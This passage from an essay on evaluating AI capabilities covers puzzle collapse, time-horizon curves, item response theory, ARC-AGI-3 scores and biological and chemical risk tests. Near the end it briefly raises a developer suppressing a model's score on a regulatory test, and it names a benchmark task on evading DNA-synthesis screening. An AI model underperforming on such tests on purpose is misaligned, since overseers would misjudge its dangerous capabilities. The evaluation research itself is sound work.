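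In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their allowance for reasoning left. For the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt so that the model only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason and had trouble following logical steps.

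A constant error rate per move doesn't explain such a sudden collapse. Claude was almost perfect with five disks. Even if "almost perfect" meant only 95%, the same error rate per move would give it a 66% chance of solving the puzzle with eight disks, but the solutions it considered at that size were nearly all wrong. The number of steps also didn't reliably predict failure across puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. The researchers suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the model had therefore seen few of them in training.

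In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the tests for the models' failures. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people have no solution with the boat the researchers specified, so the researchers marked models as failing on unsolvable puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argues that models reached limits on the length of their answers or stopped early to avoid a tedious list, and quotes one model that said it was stopping for this reason. Several models did very well with 15 disks when asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, but Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm figure.

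The objection to the unsolvable puzzles is right, but it doesn't affect the 11-move puzzle that Claude failed, which has three pairs and can be solved. The argument about length is weaker. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens (word fragments) per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens available, and solutions would reach the limit only at around 12 or 13 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and reported no cut-off answers. The remaining possibility is that models stopped early on their own, which would explain incomplete lists of moves but not illegal moves.

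Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi and writing out the moves are different abilities, and which one matters depends on the claim. A correct program may show little more than recall, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Failure to list 32,767 moves by hand is close to irrelevant to a claim about what a model can do with tools, since a model with a computer doesn't need to list them. The failure is more worrying if the claim is about long work that no program can do, such as steering an investigation as new evidence arrives.

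Later researchers have kept using the Tower of Hanoi. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro. It again describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, which it attributes to errors building up as each added disk doubles the length of the solution. *LEAD* (2026) treats the inability to recover from a mistake as the main obstacle. Its tests supply the best strategy and require the model to write the position after every move, so the researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a good move recorded wrongly. In one test, they give the model only the current position and ask for a single move, so it sees no earlier mistakes.

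*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) suggests how much more a system built around a model can do than the model alone. A Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, a model that averaged one mistake in every 1.5 million moves would complete it only about half the time. With correction, each attempt at a move can be much less accurate. If three independent attempts are each 99% accurate, for example, a majority vote is about 99.97% accurate, and more votes improve it further. But the attempts have to be independent. When Sinha's group tried majority voting on the running totals, it helped only slightly, perhaps because the attempts tended to go wrong in the same places.

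### Does failure come at a constant rate?

In work without clear steps, researchers can use time instead. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task and estimates the task length, *h*, at which a model succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, fitted a simple rule. The rule is that the model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Under this rule, the model's chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −*t*/*h*.

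This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were fairly close to this prediction, at 59 minutes for 50% and 15 minutes for 80%. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that models were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

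People did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The people may also have differed in ability, with the more able ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the models too. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results, in which the chance of success is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ). Here *λ* sets the time scale, and the failure rate falls during the task if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

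With *k* at 0.6, a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks has a 35% chance of succeeding on two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant failure rate. But the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time falls from 52 seconds to about three. The S-shaped curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the flexible curve, and Ord reports that it puts this 99% length about 20 times higher. The data contain too little information about very short tasks to decide between the two curves. An evaluator who knows the task length at which a model succeeds half the time therefore can't work out the length at which it succeeds reliably.

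Zhao shows that we can't tell from the curve whether the failure rate falls during a task either. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for a model, with a half-life of 100 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the failure rate within each task is constant. As task length increases from near zero to 10 minutes, the overall success rate drops from 100% to 72%. From 90 to 100 minutes, it drops only from 27% to 25%, because the model is already failing nearly all the hard tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

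Zhao proposes using repeated attempts to distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice on a task is as hard as succeeding once on a similar task that is twice as long. The failure rate rises with length if succeeding twice is easier than that, and falls if it is harder. In METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling rate. For all five leading models in the older of two data releases, attempts from separate batches suggested a rising rate.

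This is weak evidence that models get worse as they work. In the newer release, the result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that longer tasks are not harder per minute, which the data can't confirm. If difficulty grows faster than the time people need, a model's failure rate will seem to rise even if it works as well in the last minute as in the first. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao reports having checked the results.

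Researchers could settle the question by stopping the same task at several points and running each version many times. They could also plant a mistake partway through, as Sinha's group did with the running totals, and measure how often the model finds and repairs it.

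## Do models that do well on easy items also do well on hard ones?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others too, which is the main reason to hope that an easy test can stand in for a hard one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how strong this tendency is, using the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no model at the time had beaten the average human rater. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, keeping track of objects that people swap, and working out which shape a piece of drawing code produces. For each pair of tasks, Kearns calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on the two tasks.

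The average correlation was 0.64. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a model in the top half on one task then has about a 73% chance of being in the top half on another. But the correlation varied a lot between pairs, from 0.93 for two tasks that both involve recalling the attributes of listed things to 0.11 for a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying. At 0.11 the chance is about 54%, barely above the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. An evaluator who wants to replace one test with another therefore needs the correlation for that pair, because the average could be far from it.

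### How much of the correlation is just model size?

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. Shoe size would help you guess which of two random pupils at a school reads better, but wouldn't help much with two ten-year-olds. Model size can have a similar effect. The models in Kearns's sample had from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything.

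When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. At 0.48, the 73% chance drops to about 67%. The lower figure is more relevant for comparing models of similar size. It may still be too high for some purposes, since models with the same number of parameters can differ in how much they were trained and how good their training data was.

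Psychologists often use factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that could explain correlations between tests. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor. An earlier study of 591 models found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that such factors are mostly stand-ins for model size.

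His own method, the structured capabilities model, makes each hidden ability depend partly on model size and allows for errors specific to one task, such as those caused by a confusing answer format. It also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, because they can't fall much below the guessing rate or rise above 100%. Instead of one dominant factor, this method yields two large ones, which account for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one, which accounts for 14%. The smaller factor matters most for tasks that involve several steps of reasoning, and mainly the largest models have it.

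Kearns's results don't support his conclusion that including size exposes the general factor as an illusion. When he fitted the S-shaped curve without size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the change of curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size may still explain a good part of the correlations, as the fall to 0.48 suggests.

Kearns's prediction test is more useful to an evaluator. He hid one task at a time, fitted each method to the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. This resembles forecasting a stronger model's performance from weaker ones. Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. An existing method that summarises the scores on the other tasks reduced the error to 1.47, and Kearns's method reduced it to 1.16. Scores on other tasks therefore predict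 performance much better than size does. The evidence that his method beats the existing one is weak, because the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637) and about 70% of the average improvement comes from a single task.

All 19 tasks are multiple-choice, and the leaderboard that supplied the results closed in March 2025. The correlations also compare tasks on different subjects, so they don't directly show what happens when the subject stays the same and the items get harder.

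### Item response theory

Item response theory, which Paquin and Jain applied to MMLU, puts models and items on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds on that item half the time. The table shows how two models do on an easy item and a hard one.

| | Item of difficulty −1 | Item of difficulty 3 |
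|---|---|---|
| Model of ability 2 | 95% | 27% |
| Model of ability 4 | 99% | 73% |

The two models are 4 percentage points apart on the easy item and 46 apart on the hard one. On a test of 100 easy items they would score about 95 and 99, and much of that difference could be luck. About six hard items would distinguish them as well as 100 easy ones.

A forecast from a nearly saturated test can also change a lot with one or two answers. A model that gets 97 of the 100 easy items right has an estimated ability of about 2.5, which gives it a 37% chance on the hard item. With 99 right, the estimate rises to 3.6 and the chance to 64%. A perfect score sets no upper limit on the estimate, so an evaluator with only the easy test can't tell whether the model would pass half of the hard items or nearly all of them.

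The fuller version that Kearns uses adds two features of the item, a guessing rate *c* and a discrimination *a*, which is how steeply success rises with ability:

*c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

With four answer options and a discrimination of 1, guessing raises the two models' chances on the hard item to 45% and 80%, which narrows the gap between them from 46 points to 35.

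In the simple version, an item with a lower difficulty is easier for every model. This isn't always true in the fuller version, where the curves of a steep item and a shallow item can cross, so that the item that is harder for weak models is easier for strong ones. Both versions also assume that a single ability determines success. If the hard item requires an ability that the easy one doesn't, the formula can give a precise forecast that is completely wrong.

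### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The AI researcher François Chollet started ARC-AGI, a series of tests made of puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule and must apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people with no prior training solved each task. IntuitionLabs reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026.

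ARC-AGI-3 followed in March. People again solved every puzzle, but The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best model score of 0.37%. An April revision raised the best score to 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored between 69% and 75% on ARC-AGI-2.

The new test is harder and also different in kind. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to explore to get information, build a model of how the game works, decide what the goal is, and plan and carry out a route to it. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle supplies examples and makes the goal clear, so it mainly tests whether the model can infer a rule. The games would score higher for several abilities on the demand profiles described earlier.

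The scoring also changed. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. The human count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that completes a level in ten times as many actions gets 1% for it. But the organisers planned to stop models at five times the human count, and a model that finished every level at that limit would score about 4%. Scores below 1% therefore suggest that the models failed to finish most levels, not just that they were slow.

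Later models did far better. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from ARC Prize's official or standard set-up.

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 69–75% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | July | 88.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 81.2% |
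| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 70.3% |

The July figures for Opus 5 are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the two November scores on ARC-AGI-3 are from a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The 84.6% score on ARC-AGI-2 in February was a poor guide to how well models would handle other unfamiliar puzzles in March. The gap between scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 was an equally poor guide to the following months. If Opus 4.6's scores are taken as 69% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, the simple formula makes ARC-AGI-3 about 6.1 units harder. If both tests measured one ability, Astra's 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 would then imply about 4% on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored 62.7%, less than six months after the 0.5% result. This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats an efficiency score as a chance of success.

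The trend on the hard test itself, ARC-AGI-3, was more informative. In July the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months before GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. If that trend continued, he wrote, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. As of early December, this was too optimistic for the standard set-up, but it was much closer than the 4% forecast. He could project the trend only because models had been run on the hard test while they were still failing it.

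A results table from ARC Prize gives scores on ARC-AGI-2 and the harder ARC-AGI-3 for 19 entries dated between July and November 2026. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.89, so the models rank in nearly the same order on both tests. However, a model's score on the easier test is a much worse predictor of its actual score on the harder one. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.44%. Some of that difference may come from the test set-up, which the table doesn't state and which can change a score enormously. Even so, an evaluator should not use a high correlation between two tests to convert a score on one into a score on the other.

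Practice with this type of puzzle may also explain some of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning built, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, although his results can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize credits stronger logical reasoning instead, and both explanations could be true.

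### Failures on items that people find easy

An easy test can rule out a harder ability only if models that fail the easy items also fail the hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found many exceptions in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested several model families on tasks such as addition and anagrams and compared the models' errors with how difficult people found the items. Models that solved hard items still made mistakes on items that people found easy. Those models are several generations old and predate models that reason at length before answering.

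Some such errors will occur by chance. In the example above, the model of ability 2 would solve about 27 of 100 hard items and still miss five of 100 easy ones, even though it fits the theory perfectly. An evaluator has reason to doubt the assumed order when a model misses more easy items than its results on hard items would predict. If the model missed 20 easy items instead of five, then either the items measure different abilities or people's idea of "easy" doesn't apply to the model. The second explanation probably applies to anagrams, since language models receive text in chunks of several letters rather than as the separate letters people see.

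*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, describes a different failure, in which models that correctly defined a concept often failed to apply it. For example, a model explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote a line that didn't rhyme. The researchers argue that an exam can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. If models misunderstand it in other ways, the same questions are not enough.

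This failure is consistent with the usual order of difficulty, since plenty of students can state a definition that they can't apply. But the result undermines the habit of treating a correct definition as evidence of understanding. A correct definition would therefore be a poor basis for concluding that a model has a capability.

Models from 2026 show a much more extreme inversion. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet did badly on two-dimensional puzzle games that any person would rank as far easier. An evaluator who used the games as an easy screening test would have been wrong to conclude from the model's 7.8% score that it couldn't do original mathematics.

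In a smaller example from Witness, The Decoder reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, because the game used common mechanics. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Familiarity can affect a model's performance more than the features that make a puzzle hard for people.

Accidental cues can have a similar effect. Melanie Mitchell's 2024 post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* mentions an image classifier that appeared to recognise skin cancer but partly relied on rulers in the photographs, which were more common next to malignant tumours. Such a system might handle much subtler cases but miss an obvious tumour photographed without a ruler. Testers can check for this by changing an item's incidental features while keeping the problem the same.

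### When the test hides the ability

A model can also fail an easy item because the test requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this idea from research on children, who may understand a problem but fail to follow the instructions or express the answer. They tested the same abilities with more and less demanding methods. For instance, having a model write out an answer is more demanding than comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Models did worse with the more demanding method, and the drop was larger for smaller models.

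Such demands can distort correlations too. If two tests share an awkward answer format that only larger models handle well, their scores will rise together even if the abilities they measure are unrelated. The 19 tasks in Kearns's study are all multiple-choice, but his scoring method avoids part of this problem. It counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so every model gives one.

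OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was of this type. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran the games with two settings available to any user of its service, one that keeps earlier reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The model then scored 38.3%, compared with 7.8% officially. OpenAI claims only a tripling in its own title, so the two figures may not cover the same games, but the effect was large either way.

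Chollet accepted part of the objection. He told OpenAI that general-purpose settings are fair if they are open to all users and the tester reports them clearly, but that software built to solve the benchmark is not. ARC Prize has since published scores for both a standard set-up, in which the model can carry forward notes it selects, and a "provider adapter", which preserves its reasoning between moves. In ARC Prize's September results, GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% across the same effort levels. Faisal reports a similar difference for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with the adapter.

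The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapter score is more relevant to claims about what people could do with the model. Reporting only the standard score would make Argon look unable to finish much of a test that it nearly completes in ordinary use.

Extra software can supply an ability as well as reveal one the model already had. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with software handwritten for that purpose, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who wrote the software had in effect worked out part of the solution. By contrast, the provider adapter contains no strategy for any particular game, and Astra's 99.9% came from games that ARC Prize doesn't make public. Testers can therefore check whether an aid removes an incidental demand or does the model's work for it by trying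 the same aid on tasks that the aid's designers have never seen.

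## How are biological and chemical capability tests built to match the danger threshold?

Anthropic and OpenAI each set two danger thresholds for biology and chemistry. The lower thresholds concern people who want to make a known weapon but lack the skill. A model at Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, is very similar and applies to a model that could meaningfully help novices create a known threat.

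The upper thresholds concern new weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 requires "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which the company considers the limiting factor in developing such weapons. The Critical threshold in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also covers a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can carry out every step of making a biological threat without human help.

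Except in that last case, each threshold describes what a person can achieve with a model's help, which no set of questions tests directly. A model may contain all the information a novice needs, but the novice still has to ask for it, understand the answer and apply it in a laboratory.

Small changes in the wording of a threshold can also change which tests match it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such actors significant uplift, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. A model can help an expert by searching the literature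 faster, but to substitute for the expert, it also needs to judge which ideas are promising. A test of literature search that suited the old wording would therefore be too easy for the new one.

### From quiz questions to laboratory work

Developers use several kinds of test to narrow the gap. Those lower in the table generally come closer to the thresholds.

| Test | What the model has to produce | What the test leaves out |
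|---|---|---|
| WMDP | The right option on a question about hazard-related knowledge | Using the knowledge to solve a practical problem |
| LAB-Bench | The right option on a research task, such as interpreting a figure | Problems without listed answers, and dangerous work in particular |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Every correct statement about a laboratory problem | Getting the facts of the problem from an inexperienced user |
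| Written plan | A plan or set of instructions for graders to mark | Whether the plan works |
| Agentic test | A result obtained by running biological software | Making the design and testing it physically |
| Laboratory check | Instructions or code that somebody tries out in a laboratory | Whether a novice with poor equipment could do something dangerous |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed the tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI and thought many of the WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. They suggested this is because WMDP's designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. A quiz is enough to check whether a fact has been removed from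 a model.

FutureHouse's LAB-Bench covers biology research broadly, including DNA and protein sequences, figures and protocols. It draws on published work and wasn't designed to measure dangerous skills. One part, ProtocolQA, consists of protocols with planted errors. Ho and Berg add to Batalis's objections that somebody who wanted to misuse a published protocol could look up the correct version.

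By mid-2025, models had largely saturated WMDP and the parts of LAB-Bench that developers use most, and they had clearly outscored experts on most such tests. But in 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, below the expert baseline of 54%. The subject matter was the same, so much of the earlier success probably depended on having answers to choose from.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about problems in complex virology experiments, often with images. They test tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

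In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times per test. Over that period, the best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists did.

The model's score is twice the experts', but its advantage in judging whether a piece of laboratory advice is right is probably smaller. SecureBio uses a multiple-response format in which the test-taker must select all the correct answers, so one wrong judgment loses the whole question. Suppose each question has five statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly with the same independent probability, *p*. The chance of getting the question right is then *p*⁵, so the experts' score of 22% corresponds to judging about 74%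 of statements correctly, and the model's score of 44% to about 85%.

Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real danger than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because the tacit knowledge it tests would be useful to someone working with animal viruses. Anthropic still used VCT as a CB-1 evaluation in June 2026, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5. The main gap is that specialists write the questions and know which details matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may leave out the detail that would explain the failure, and VCT doesn't test whether the model would ask for it.

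### Written plans

A test of written plans has no answer options, which makes marking harder. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) from the think tank RAND had a model write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures and used an automated marker. ("Dual-use" describes knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses.) The results indicated that the model could give relevant instructions, but the researchers said they needed a more rigorous study of the marker's accuracy. One difficulty was how to mark the order of the steps, since instructions that contain every correct step in the wrong order could satisfy a checklist but fail in a laboratory.

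Professional research tasks marked against expert-written criteria are also still difficult for models. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model, passed 36% of 750 such tasks, the highest rate among the five models tested.

Anthropic has experts write and grade plans when it assesses the most advanced biological risks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on a scenario about rare-earth elements. They had 16 hours and the model's help.

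Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task in the time allowed without the model. But no report for any model has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 cited literature with little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were.

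These results match the two wordings of Anthropic's upper threshold quite well. The time saved is evidence that the model significantly helps experts, and the low feasibility scores are evidence that it can't substitute for the rarest experts. The time saved is the weaker measurement because it relies on graders' estimates and participants' opinions. A comparison group working without the model would show how long the task takes unaided. The feasibility scores are also limited, because graders judged plans that nobody had carried out.

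### Biological software and laboratory checks

Some biological design work is done entirely on a computer, using specialised software that normally requires expertise. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and take a series of actions, might operate this software for someone who couldn't do so alone. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on choosing suitable software and then on running two programs used in protein research.

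Many of the seven models scored near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, with or without answer options. All seven did worse when a question described a realistic project and left them to work out which function it needed. Some of the drop came from refusals and content filters, which blocked many of the riskier questions, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

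When the models had to run the software, most could not complete the tasks every time. The researchers thought a user's knowledge might matter, so they wrote prompts with increasing biological detail. The extra detail helped on some tasks, such as redesigning a harmless fluorescent protein, but many models appeared to do worse with it on another task. The models often failed because they mishandled data or had trouble working unaided, and biological information does little to fix either problem.

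Developers are already trying to make models better at handling files and running software, because ordinary customers want that. A model could therefore get much better at biological tasks that require these skills without learning any more biology. The safety margin could then shrink without any change in the model's scores on a biology quiz.

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces ABC-Bench, a benchmark that is closer to practical work. Its tasks include designing DNA fragments, evading DNA suppliers' screening, and writing code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot. The researchers tested eight models and collected 175 hours of work from human experts for comparison. SecureBio reports that models can do all three tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have used the benchmark on their own models.

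ABC-Bench also includes a physical laboratory experiment. Running a protocol in a laboratory can expose mistakes that a grader missed on paper. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models could increasingly produce feasible protocols for parts of dual-use laboratory work. But when trained staff with good equipment carry out a model's instructions, their skill may make up for gaps in the text. A successful check therefore shows that a competent laboratory can use the instructions, while CB-1 concerns people without access to such a laboratory.

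### A chemistry test for the government

Scale AI developed DualChem with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and published it in October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions written by chemistry experts and reviewed by evaluators with PhD-level expertise. The questions cover work such as designing, making and purifying molecules, and each could come from a legitimate researcher or from somebody with harmful aims.

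More than 30 models averaged about 50% on the questions, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and about 48% with it. These participants are a good match for the person in CB-1, because *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. However, the outcome is a poor match, because they only answered questions. The rise of 16 percentage points shows that models help chemistry graduates find correct answers, but it doesn't measure how many more of them could complete a synthesis.

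DualChem also tests whether models recognise risk. The models often identified a question as possibly dual-use and answered it anyway, and their ratings of its severity agreed only weakly with those of experts. Sehwag told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that she had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. That finding concerns safeguards, and a capability threshold needs a separate measurement. A model that could answer every question but refused to would be safer to release, but it would still have the capability, and someone might get around the refusals.

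Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train on them. This makes a high score easier to trust, since a model can't have memorised the answers, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging for themselves how demanding the questions are.

### What remains informative after saturation

When a benchmark's average score nears the maximum, some of its items may still separate the best models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND used item response theory to look for such items and to learn what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks no longer give useful information, but a group of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers have theoretical reasons to connect with real-world risk.

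An average over all the items can hide most of the progress, because items that nearly every model gets right barely separate the models. Suppose a test has 100 items and the best models always get 70 of them right. If a new model raises success on the other 30 from 20% to 60%, its overall score rises only from 76% to 88%. A reader who sees only the overall score might miss that the model has tripled its success on the items that still separate models. Developers could avoid this by reporting the hard items separately, as a school would look at Webb's level-3 items on their own.

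Item response theory can't show that the hard items are the dangerous ones. An item may be hard because it needs rare practical knowledge, its wording is confusing, or its answer key is wrong. Ellison and colleagues used a separate taxonomy to interpret the tasks, so the connection with danger still depends on expert judgment.

### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the kinds of evidence that AI makes biological attacks more likely. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom, followed by evaluations of models, then studies of whether AI helps people in real laboratories. Actual attacks and near misses are at the top. Evaluations range from simple quizzes to tasks where agents redesign a genome, so tests in that tier can differ greatly in what they require.

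The ranking depends partly on cost. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model. A laboratory study with enough participants costs millions, so SecureBio expects researchers to repeat such studies perhaps once a year. SecureBio compares evaluations to the test-tube experiments that drug developers run before clinical trials.

SecureBio proposes using expensive laboratory studies to check cheaper benchmarks. Researchers would record where a model failed to get participants past a common mistake, then look for the same failure in a benchmark. If a newer model did better on that benchmark, they would have some reason to expect it to help people more, without repeating the study. SecureBio calls such benchmarks "correlates of uplift". The idea is sound, but establishing a correlation would require several laboratory studies with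 different models, which would take several years at one study a year.

SecureBio builds evaluations and so has an interest in defending them, but it is frank about their weaknesses. It says that once a score affects regulation, a company could suppress its model's performance on the test while the underlying ability continues to grow. It also says that the relationship between scores and potential harm is poorly understood.

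### How developers decide when the tests run out

Anthropic had to make a decision of this kind in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy then required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use biological or similar weapons. The model's *System card* (2025) covers nearly every type of test described so far, including knowledge questions, LAB-Bench, virology troubleshooting, computational biology and trials in which people used the model to plan.

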